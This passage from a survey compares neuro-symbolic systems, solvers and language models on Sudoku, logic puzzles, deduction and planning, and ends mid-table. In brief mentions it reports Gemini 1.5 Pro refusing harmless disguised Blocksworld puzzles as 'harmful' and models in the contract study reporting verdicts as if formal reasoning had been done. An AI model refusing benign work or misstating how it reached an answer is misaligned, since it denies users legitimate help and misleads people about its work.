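An arrow that points the same way as the "true" arrow represents a statement that is certainly true. An arrow at a right angle to the "true" arrow represents a statement with an even chance of being true, and one that points the opposite way represents a statement that is certainly false. The solver turns the arrows for the blank cells one at a time until they settle, and training adjusts the clauses so that the arrows settle on the correct solution.

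After training on 9,000 solved puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. A convolutional network solved 72.6% of its training puzzles but only 0.04% of the new ones. A second convolutional network, which was also given the locations of the blank cells, solved 15.1% of the new ones. The researchers then scrambled the 729 statements in the same way in every puzzle, so that rows and blocks no longer formed a visible pattern. SATNet still scored 98.3%, and both convolutional networks scored 0%. SATNet also learned a quite different task, telling whether a string of 40 binary digits contains an odd number of ones.

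SATNet's solver is therefore general, but the rules it learns for a 9×9 grid can't be used on a larger one, because its clauses refer to the smaller grid's 729 statements. The puzzles were also fairly easy, with about 36 of the 81 cells already filled in, and a hand-written solver with the rules built in can solve all of them.

### The leaked labels

SATNet's most impressive result was on pictures of Sudoku puzzles. Wang and colleagues put a digit-reading network in front of the solver and trained the two together, and the system solved 63.2% of new puzzles. They could have expected about 75% at best, because a network that recognises 99.2% of digits reads all 36 of a puzzle's starting digits correctly only about 75% of the time. The system seemed to have learned from solutions alone both to read digits and to play Sudoku.

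In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023, first presented in 2020), Chang, Flokas and colleagues traced this success to a flaw in the training program. The program compared the system's output with the whole solved Sudoku, including the starting digits that the network had been shown as pictures, and so gave the network the correct label for every picture. When the researchers left those digits out of the comparison, the score on pictured puzzles fell to 0% in all ten runs. The score on puzzles given as symbols stayed at 97.6%, because there the solver copies the starting digits and comparing them adds no information.

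Even with the leak, eight of the ten runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the network first learned to read digits from the leaked labels, and the solver learned Sudoku only afterwards. Chang and colleagues point out that with such labels, it would be better to train the digit reader separately. They also tried a much easier task, in which the system had to read one digit and learn which of ten outputs it matched. Some versions of SATNet did no better than chance, although careful tuning raised accuracy to 99%. Letting errors pass through a logic layer evidently does not ensure that the network learns from them. At the start of training, SATNet had neither a working reader nor the right rules, and it probably needed one of them to learn the other.

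### Right answers from wrong symbols

DeepProbLog avoids that deadlock because its rule is correct from the start, but its network can still learn the wrong meanings for the symbols. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls these failures reasoning shortcuts: the system fits its training answers perfectly while misreading its input.

Suppose the only training sums are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A network could read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 and make no errors, because 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 7 = 12. Every training sum combines a digit from the group 0, 2, 4 with one from the group 6, 8. The network can therefore add any amount to its readings of one group and subtract it from its readings of the other, as long as all the results are digits:

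| Written digit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Shifted by 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Shifted by 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Shifted by 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Shifted by 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Shifted by 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

All six readings give the right answer to every training sum, but five of them are shortcuts. The mistake appears only when the problem changes. With a shift of 1, the network would read 6 + 8 as 5 + 7 and answer 12. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like this one, where symbols can be exchanged without breaking any rule.

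More data helps only if it rules out some of the shortcuts. The sum 0 + 8 = 8 would add nothing, because all six readings fit it, but 6 + 8 = 14 would eliminate all five shortcuts. The product 0 × 6 = 0 would also eliminate all five, because none of them gives 0. Requiring the network to read different digits as different numbers would eliminate four of the shortcuts but not the shift by 5.

Marconato and colleagues found the same problem in real training. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight of even digits and eight of odd digits. The systems scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits. No single remedy worked for all three. Labelling some of the digits and adding a penalty that encouraged the network to use all ten raised DeepProbLog's digit score to 88. In a separate test, training on both sums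 and products raised it from 0 to 99.8.

Even a network trained on every possible pair can learn a shortcut if it reads both images at once. For example, it can report "0 and 7" for any pair that adds up to 7. When the researchers trained DeepProbLog models this way, 96.7% of those that fitted the data had learned a shortcut. None did when the network had to read each image separately, because sums such as 3 + 3 = 6 then determine how it must read each digit. Requiring separate reading is also a kind of built-in knowledge, although it is not a rule of logic.

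The consequences could be worse outside arithmetic. Suppose a self-driving car has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". It can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time it should. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into people. On a test with real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for choosing actions but only 39.4 for recognising what those actions depended on.

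Shortcuts also weaken the argument that people can check built-in logic. The car's explanation for stopping would be a red light, and the inference would be valid, but there would be no red light. Labelling the symbols is the most direct protection, but avoiding the need for labels was one of the main attractions of training through a logic layer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (revised August 2026) reports that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that doesn't need much labelling.

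### Hard Sudoku without a solver

In 2025 two small networks learned to solve much harder Sudoku puzzles with no solver inside them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a network, HRM, and a test, Sudoku-Extreme, in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, a paper from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. They measured difficulty by how often a good hand-written solver had to take back a guess. The average for Sudoku-Extreme was 22 times per puzzle, against 0.45 for a recent collection of handmade puzzles.

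HRM has 27 million parameters and consists of two transformers, one of which updates several times for each update of the other. The network goes over each puzzle up to 16 times, and each pass after the first starts from the internal state that the previous pass reached. During training, the training program corrects the network's answer after every pass. HRM learned from 1,000 puzzles and solved 55% of the test puzzles. An ordinary transformer of the same size solved none after training on 1,000 puzzles and only 16.9% after training on 3.8 million.

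Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, showed that most of HRM's design was unnecessary. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one network with two layers and, for Sudoku, 5 million parameters. It keeps the puzzle, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as scratch paper. It updates the scratch paper six times and then the answer once. It repeats this cycle three times in each of 16 passes, so it applies the same network 336 times. It solved 87.4% of the puzzles. Doubling the number of layers lowered the score to 79.5%, with a similar total amount of computation. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that HRM could do without its hierarchy. A single transformer that repeatedly revised its answer solved up to 51.4% of a sample of 500 puzzles.

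These networks have no clauses and no search program, so they are good evidence that training can produce a skill that looks very much like deduction. But people supplied some knowledge of Sudoku through the training data. The researchers made many versions of each of the 1,000 puzzles by exchanging digits and rearranging bands of rows. Exchanging digits alone gives 362,880 versions of each puzzle, and only someone who knows the rules can tell that they are all valid.

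HRM also learned something different from the rules as a person would state them. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM can fail a puzzle with a single blank cell. On another easy puzzle, with one row missing, it found the right answer on its first two passes and then replaced it with wrong ones. HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, so easy ones are a distribution shift for it, but a system that applied the rules of Sudoku would solve them easily.

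Changing the grid size hurts performance even more. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of HRM trained on 9×9 grids, which solved 63.5% of new 9×9 puzzles but none of the 4×4 ones. It filled in 29% of the blank cells in the 4×4 puzzles correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing among four digits. To adapt a hand-written solver, a programmer would only have to change the grid size.

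A network trained only on Sudoku is therefore as confined to its domain as an expert system. The training method, like AlphaZero's, is more general, and versions of both networks learned to find paths through mazes and to solve some ARC puzzles. But each domain requires separate training, and often a different network design. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026), which describes a related method, uses a network of 7 million parameters for Sudoku, one of 25 million for logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and one of 8 million for mazes.

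HRM's designers also tested three general language models on Sudoku-Extreme, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored 0%. Those models date from early 2025 and their successors reason far better, so the scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. The test also covered only solving the puzzles in a chain of thought. A model that can write and run programs could more easily write a Sudoku solver, because the program is short and language models have seen many examples.

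### Letting a general model read the symbols

A foundation model, a large, broadly trained model that people can use for many tasks, can also replace the specially trained network in a hybrid. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* that it usually should. In their design, the foundation model identifies the symbols in response to a written prompt, and a program then reasons about them. The systems that gave general models a physics simulator for CLEVRER divided the work in a similar way.

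This approach guards well against reasoning shortcuts, because a foundation model has already learned what a 3 looks like from a vast range of material and isn't trained on the narrow set of sums that could distort it. Stein and colleagues compared prompting with specially trained networks on five tasks, using models from 2025 or earlier. Prompting was more accurate by 39 percentage points on questions about family relationships in a story and by 15 on CLEVR. The trained networks were more accurate by 11 points on sums of five handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten arithmetic and 31 on identifying plants from their leaves. Larger foundation models generally narrowed the gap or overtook the trained networks.

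Some of the trained networks' advantage came from reaching correct answers with wrong symbols. Among questions that only the trained system answered correctly, it had identified the right symbols in 14% of cases on CLEVR, 16% on leaves and none on family relationships. In one story it wrongly identified Benjamin as Timothy's son, which happened to lead to the right answer. These were selected cases, so they don't show how often the trained systems misread things overall. The trained systems also coped worse with change. Slight noise in the images of handwritten arithmetic lowered their scores by 21 points, compared with 6 for the prompted systems.

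The program still helped. As the family questions required more steps, Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed accurate with a program but got worse when it reasoned in a chain of thought. Newer models may need the program less. Small trained networks still have the advantage of using less computing power. DeepProbLog's digit reader had only 44,000 parameters, and Stein and colleagues accept that such networks make sense where computing power is limited. They also recommend further training for subjects that a foundation model has seen little of.

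People had chosen the symbols and written the program for all five tasks. Stein and colleagues see this manual work as the main problem left to solve. A foundation model can write the program instead, but in their CLEVR example ChatGPT wrote one that gave the wrong answer. Models have since become much better at programming, so program writing is the part of the design most likely to have improved.

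## Deduction in ordinary language: theorem provers against language models

A system that works from pictures has to find symbols before it can reason about them, but the words of an English problem are already symbols, so the difficulty is working out what the sentences imply. McCarthy wanted his advice taker to do this with sentences of formal logic. By 2020 researchers were asking whether a neural network could do it with English sentences.

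### Learning to apply stated rules

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained a transformer called RuleTaker on questions such as "If Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, is Bob green?" A conventional program wrote the questions by making up sets of at most 16 facts and 9 rules, working out everything that followed from each set, and turning the results into simple English. Any statement that did not follow counted as false. The network received the sentences and the right answers, but no inference rules.

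The question about Bob takes two steps because two rules have to apply in turn. A network trained on questions of up to three steps answered 97.6% of five-step questions correctly. A network trained on at most two steps scored 37.2% on them, and one trained on at most one step scored 12.3%, although guessing would give about 50%. These two networks probably failed to find the proof, treated the statement as unproven, and so got both the statement and its negation wrong.

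RuleTaker also scored above 90% on five of six versions of two problems written by other people. When crowdworkers reworded the rules in more natural English, it scored 66%, which rose to 98% after training on such rewordings. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the network's answers matched those of a formal reasoner, and left open whether it was reasoning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found that even this match could be fragile. Their problems were simpler than RuleTaker's, with facts and rules about one person, Alice, and at most six steps of reasoning. They generated the problems with two programs. One chose facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements followed. The other decided at random which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Either program could produce any problem of this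 kind, and the same logic solved them all.

A network called BERT, trained on problems from the first program, answered 95.5% of that program's six-step problems correctly, but only 57.3% of the second program's. After training on problems from both programs, it scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the two, but only 55.2% after the researchers slightly changed the second program. Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every problem from either program, which shows that the network was large enough for the task but that training had not found such parameters.

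The network learned easier ways to predict the answer. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so a problem with many rules is more likely to have the answer "true". In the first program's problems, the answer was "true" about half the time when there were 38 rules and 93% of the time when there were 80. Counting rules is much easier than chaining them together, and learning either one lowers the training loss. But unlike valid inference, the link between the number of rules and the answer depends on how the problems were generated.

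When the researchers rebalanced most of the training problems so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, the score on the second program's six-step problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Rebalancing required generating ten times as many problems, and it addressed only one cue among many. For example, the answer was "true" for 99% of problems with exactly 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length. There are too many such combinations for anyone to list or remove them all.

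Unlike DeepProbLog, whose reasoning shortcuts applied the right rule to the wrong symbols, BERT had the right symbols but learned the wrong rule. The finding also weakens RuleTaker's result, since its five-step questions came from the same program as its training questions and may have contained the same cues. However, BERT is tiny by today's standards and had to answer without writing any steps. The experiment is good evidence that a network can score highly on familiar problems without having learned logic, but weak evidence that no network can learn it.

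### Harry and the missing premise

If networks learn the wrong inference rules, people can use a solver with the correct rules built in. Two systems used a language model only to translate English into logic, and left the deduction to a solver. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used four solvers for different types of problem. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had the model write ten translations, ran each through the theorem prover Prover9, and took the most common answer.

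An example from LINC shows how the translation can go wrong. The text states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. Does Harry gain knowledge? The model translated the two premises as

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{Person}(x) \wedge \text{Reads}(x,y) \wedge \text{Book}(y) \Rightarrow \text{Gains}(x,\text{knowledge})\big)$$

$$\text{Reads}(\text{Harry},\text{Walden})$$

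To apply the rule to Harry, the prover needs three facts: that Harry is a person, that he read *Walden*, and that *Walden* is a book. It has only the second. The text mentions that *Walden* is a book, but this was lost in translation to formulas. The text never mentions that Harry is a person, because every reader assumes it. The prover therefore can't prove either that Harry gains knowledge or that he doesn't, so it returns "uncertain". That answer is wrong for the English but correct for the formulas, which would also be true if Harry were a computer that reads aloud. With the two missing facts added, the proof takes one step.

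Lenat's staff spent decades writing down premises like "Harry is a person". A language model learns most of these premises in training and could state this one if asked, but the solver can use only what is in the formulas.

Other translations lost information stated in the text. One turned "Nazi German politician" into a single property, so the prover could not conclude that the man was German. Some translations, including 13% of GPT-4's, broke the grammar of the logic. Such faults mostly remove information and seldom add false information, so LINC was more likely to miss a conclusion than to draw a false one. On FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts, 93% of its "true" and "false" answers with GPT-4 were right, compared with 81% for the same model using a chain of thought. But LINC found only 60% of the cases where "true" or "false" was correct, while the chain of thought found 75%.

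With chain of thought, GPT-4 made errors of logic. In one problem, the premises were that students with an F1 visa must apply for permission to work and that Mike must apply for permission. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, which does not follow. The two methods failed in different ways, so they mostly failed on different problems. At least one was wrong on 74 problems, but both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those were ambiguous or faulty.

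The two methods scored about the same overall on FOLIO. On ProofWriter, which uses computer-generated sentences, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with LINC, 26 points more than with a chain of thought. Logic-LM's results were also mixed. With GPT-4, it scored 8 to 12 points higher than a chain of thought on four tests and 16 points lower on the fifth. The paper's headline gain of 18.4% is a relative figure for the older GPT-3.5 and amounts to about nine points. On questions from the American law school admission test, only a third of GPT-4's translations ran.

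The error messages that Logic-LM's solvers returned to the model helped it correct the grammar of its translations but not their meaning. On FOLIO, they raised the share of GPT-4's translations that were executable from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of the executable translations stayed at about 80%. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) describes how a translation that reverses an implication or leaves out a requirement can still run and receive a valid certificate from the solver.

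### Checking the steps instead

A single bad formula can spoil the translation of a whole problem, so one remedy is to translate less at a time. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) describes a system in which the language model first writes a proof in English, along with its own answer. A prover then checks each step separately, using only the premises that the step cites. If the model answered "true" or "false", the system keeps that answer. If it answered "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the original premises and the steps that passed.

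They compared this system with the earlier methods on five models of different sizes from different companies, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. The average scores were:

| Test | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | LINC | Step-by-step checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (simple, artificial) | 99.5% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (artificial) | 87.0% | 81.6% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 80.9% | 83.1% | 78.0% | 88.4% |
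| ProverQA (6 to 9 steps) | 65.0% | 73.9% | 64.8% | 78.8% |

The models seldom reasoned badly. The check passed 93% of the steps they proposed, and they rarely answered "true" when the correct answer was "false", or the reverse. Their usual mistake was to stop too early. On ProverQA they answered "uncertain" to 47% of the questions that had a definite answer, after chains of steps that were mostly valid but about half as long as they needed to be. This is a failure of search, which a prover is well suited to correct. The prover changed 326 wrong answers of "uncertain" to the right answer and made only 19 correct answers wrong.

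Most of the prover's wrong answers came from contradictory translations, such as one that misread "either ... or". Every statement follows validly from a contradiction, so even a sound prover can then prove whatever it tries to. The comparison is also limited because the language models wrote only short chains of thought. Reasoning models write much longer ones, which should make stopping early less of a problem. Developers can also use a prover during training, as in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), where a solver checks intermediate deductions.

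All four tests consist of short sentences written for testing. Real contracts are harder to translate, and the solver did worse on them. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and asked whether a further statement followed, conflicted or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.1% when it read the English directly, 83.0% when it translated the clauses into logic and then judged the formulas itself, and 74.5% when the solver Z3 judged them. The other four models also judged the formulas better than Z3 did, by 5 to 21 points.

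The researchers put much of this down to incomplete formulas and faulty code for the solver, but they also found it unclear which unstated assumptions a reader is allowed to make. One contract limited the use of information to the purpose for which a party had disclosed it. To conclude that the recipient may not use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement, a reader must assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by the strict standard of logic, they changed 71 from "follows" to "neither", and two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of cases. Unlike in the example of Harry, where the missing premise was obvious, people may disagree in law about whether a premise is missing at all.

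Claude's 83.0% also comes without a guarantee that its conclusions follow from the premises, which is the main reason for using logic. The models sometimes reported a verdict as if they had carried out the formal reasoning, but the solver reached a different verdict from the same formulas.

### Six houses, then eight

Logic puzzles suit a solver much better, because they leave almost nothing unstated and someone can make them as large as they like. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 puzzles of the kind in which a row of houses has different occupants, drinks, hobbies and so on. In a small one, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses, and there are six clues:

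1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

By clue 4, the milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so is not in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2. Eric is therefore in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. That leaves house 2 for Arnold and house 1 for Peter. The photographer is not in house 1, so must be Eric.

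With *N* houses and *M* features, there are (*N*!)^*M* ways to fill in the grid, where *N*! is the number of possible orders of *N* things. The puzzle above has 6³ = 216. The largest in ZebraLogic, with six houses and six features, has 720⁶, or about 10¹⁷. Small puzzles can usually be solved by one deduction after another, but in many large ones the solver has to make an assumption and go back when it leads to a contradiction.

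GPT-4o, which had not been trained to write long chains of thought, solved most of the small puzzles and almost none of the large ones. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, could handle much larger puzzles but still solved fewer than half of the largest group. Lin and colleagues called this decline in accuracy the curse of complexity and suggested that it might reflect an inherent limit.

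Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, show how well a solver can do on the same puzzles. In their system, a language model turns each clue into a call to one of a set of ready-made functions, and a solver fills in the grid. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, which gives the system a check on the translation that Harry's problem lacked. If the solver finds no solution, the model must have made some clue too strict, and if it finds several, some clue is too loose. Either way, the model tries again. (A wrong translation can still have a single solution, so the check is not perfect.)

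| System | Under 10³ possible grids | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| Devstral Small 2 with a solver | 97.5% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% |

Devstral Small 2, a Mistral model with only 24 billion parameters, solved 97.9% of all the puzzles with the solver. In June 2026, the best score on the official leaderboard for a model without a solver was 91.7%, by o3-mini, a model from January 2025. Skaisgiris and colleagues then made 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses, ten features and 10⁴⁶ possible grids. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of these with their solver, compared with 40.5% for Logic-LM.

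Without a solver, gpt-oss-20b solved none, because it reached its limit of about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on every puzzle. On the original puzzles, the models without a solver had only 4,096 tokens, fewer than o1 had needed on average. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence of what a strong reasoning model could do with a generous limit. They do show that a solver reduces how much a model has to write. A model working alone must write out its search, while one with a solver writes a translation whose length depends mainly on the number of clues.

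With each generation, the strongest models handle larger problems. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a list of either-or conditions could all hold at once. Claude Opus 4 mostly failed beyond ten variables, while GPT-5 remained reliable at fifty. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest problems, but Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on the same measure. Size still mattered for GPT-5 on Keen, an arithmetic relative of Sudoku. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it solved all fifteen of the easier instances but none of the five hard ones, even though it used about 40,000 tokens on each of those. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models.

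On large puzzles with plainly worded clues, the solver is more accurate and costs less than every model in these comparisons, but it is less general. Skaisgiris and colleagues wrote functions for eight types of clue, and a ninth type would need another function. GPT-5 attempted 21 kinds of puzzle without anyone adding code for them.

A language model that writes its own program for a general solver falls between the two approaches. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) gave GPT-4o one example of how to state a problem in Python and let a solver do the search. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.2% to 71.7%. On science questions whose reasoning depends on the unstated meanings of words, the same model scored 81.8% with a chain of thought and 27.4% when it had to write a program in the logic language Prolog. He and Wang conclude that a solver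 helps when a problem requires a lot of search and leaves little implicit.

### Why writing out steps helps

The gap between GPT-4o and o1 comes largely from the length of their chains of thought. GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens per puzzle, and o1 about 5,000. On puzzles where Z3 ran into up to about 20 contradictions, an earlier version of o1 wrote roughly 400 tokens for each one. Beyond about 30 contradictions, the chains stopped growing and the model began to fail.

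A transformer needs the extra text because it has a fixed number of layers. In the BERT whose weights Zhang and colleagues set by hand, the first layer reads the sentences, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions earlier layers have established. For the question about Bob, one layer establishes that he is rough and the next that he is green. BERT's twelve layers are enough for up to ten steps, and an eleventh step would need another layer. Some long calculations have shortcuts that fit into fewer layers, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for deductions of every length.

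Reading a longer text does not help with this, because the layers process all the words side by side. Writing does help, because each new word goes back in at the first layer. If the model writes "Bob is rough", it can start from that fact and use all its layers for what follows. A network with *L* layers that writes *k* words before its answer can perform up to

$$L \times (k+1)$$

rounds of calculation in sequence. With 12 layers, that is 12 rounds for an immediate answer and 612 after fifty words.

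*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proves that an idealised transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of steps it may write also grows polynomially with the problem's length. Polynomial growth is growth no faster than some fixed power of that length. As with BERT, the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Chain of thought also doesn't make hard problems easy. All known methods for solving large puzzles of the ZebraLogic kind can take exponentially many steps, whether a solver or a language model carries them out.

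Experiments on current models fit the theory. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested simple tasks such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a long list. These tasks are hard for a transformer to do in one step because of a related limit on how much information it can pass from one part of the text to another. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the lists grew longer. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew in proportion to the length of the list. It needed no written reasoning for easier tasks such as finding the largest number.

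### What happens inside the network

Test scores cannot show whether a network has learned an inference procedure or a collection of cues, so some researchers have examined networks' internal computations. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through small trees. The model received a tree's links in random order, its root, and a goal at the tip of a branch, and had to write out the path from the root to the goal.

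The researchers worked out how the network did this by changing its internal numbers and observing the effect on its answers. The network starts at the goal and moves one link closer to the root in each layer. Many theorem provers also work back from the conclusion to the premises, a method known as backward chaining. If the path is too long for the number of layers, the network works on several stretches of it at the same time and then joins them.

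Nobody had programmed backward chaining into this network, so training can produce a recognisable inference procedure. However, the task was favourable, because a branching tree has many paths forward from the root but only one back from any tip. The network therefore never had to choose between steps, and most of the difficulty of deduction lies in that choice. It had also trained on only one kind of problem.

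Yukang Yang and colleagues studied a general language model, Llama 3 70B, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave it patterns like those Marcus had played to infants, such as "ga ti ga", and asked it to continue them with new words. They traced its answers to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. Heads in the early layers replace each word with its role in the pattern, such as "first item" or "second item". Heads in the middle layers predict the next role, and heads in the later layers retrieve the word that fills it.

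A role that any word can fill is much like a variable in logic, such as the *x* in "if *x* is big, then *x* is rough". Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded a mechanism that would make networks treat new combinations like old ones, and ordinary training on text seems to have produced one here. This supports Browning and LeCun's view that networks can learn to manipulate symbols. But completing a pattern is not deduction, and an inference rule needs more than a variable.

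A network can also contain such a mechanism and still rely on cues. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave models lists of conditions and asked whether all the conditions in each list could be true together. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model from the same family as the one Yang studied, answered yes for 88.3% of the lists whose conditions could not all be true. A model that answers yes this often scores well on a test in which most lists can be satisfied. To find out which correct answers involved any reasoning, the researchers also required each yes to include values that made every condition true, and used a program to check them.

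## Planning: classical planners against language models

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, whereas deduction means working out what follows from the facts. McCarthy's example of a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport is a planning problem. Researchers have spent decades improving hand-written programs for such problems, and they enter them in the International Planning Competition. Language models can therefore be compared with very good programs on the same problems, and a simple program can check every plan.

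### What a planner receives

A classical planner reads two files, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The domain file lists the possible actions and the kinds of facts that can be true. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The task file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal.

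The field's standard example is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves blocks around a table. It has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The hand can unstack block C from block A only if C is on A, nothing is on C, and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand holds C and nothing is on A.

Suppose that C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

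1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Stacking B on C first would achieve half the goal in two actions. But it would leave A under both other blocks, and the planner would then need eight more actions.

To find a plan, the planner applies every permitted action to the starting situation, then to each resulting situation, and so on. With three blocks and a hand, there are only 22 situations, so it could try them all, but ten blocks can be arranged on a table in about 59 million ways. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how many actions remain, and explore the situations with the lowest estimates first.

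One common heuristic estimates how many actions a plan needs as if actions never made anything false. From the start of the example, getting B onto C takes two actions. Getting A onto B takes three, because the hand still counts as empty after it lifts C. The estimate is five actions, and the true number is six. A planner can calculate this estimate for any domain from the files alone. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, used the heuristic to rank fairly small problems from three domains by difficulty. The heuristic's average rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A neural network they designed for the job and trained on other domains scored 0.40.

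A planner is general in the sense that its program contains nothing about blocks. The same program can plan parcel deliveries, lift journeys or the movement of boxes around a warehouse. If the rules change, someone edits the domain file. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), for example, one extra condition kept a robot out of locked rooms. But someone has to write the file, and classical planning assumes that it states every relevant fact and that each action has one certain result. Blocksworld leaves out nearly everything about real blocks, so it needs only five kinds of fact and four actions.

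### Disguised blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The models received the rules in English and one solved example. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the problems, and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%.

PlanBench also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names with unrelated words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The rules stay the same, so a planner takes the same steps. A language model might solve the plain version by applying the stated preconditions and effects, or by relying on material in its training text about stacking things and similar problems. Only the first method works equally well on the disguised version.

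The early models relied on the second. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 reached only 10% even with the key for translating the disguised words back.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Misleading words can themselves cause failures (Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised problems, saying that doing so would be harmful), so the researchers also tried random strings of characters. o1-preview scored 37.3% on those, although the prompt format had also changed. On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 steps, it scored 23.6%. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised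 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans, which were necessarily wrong, for 54. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all 600 of the original problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each.

### The planners lose their lead

Much harder problems gave a different result a year later. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. The language models had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The planners had 30 minutes per task on ordinary hardware. The researchers later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026:

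| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
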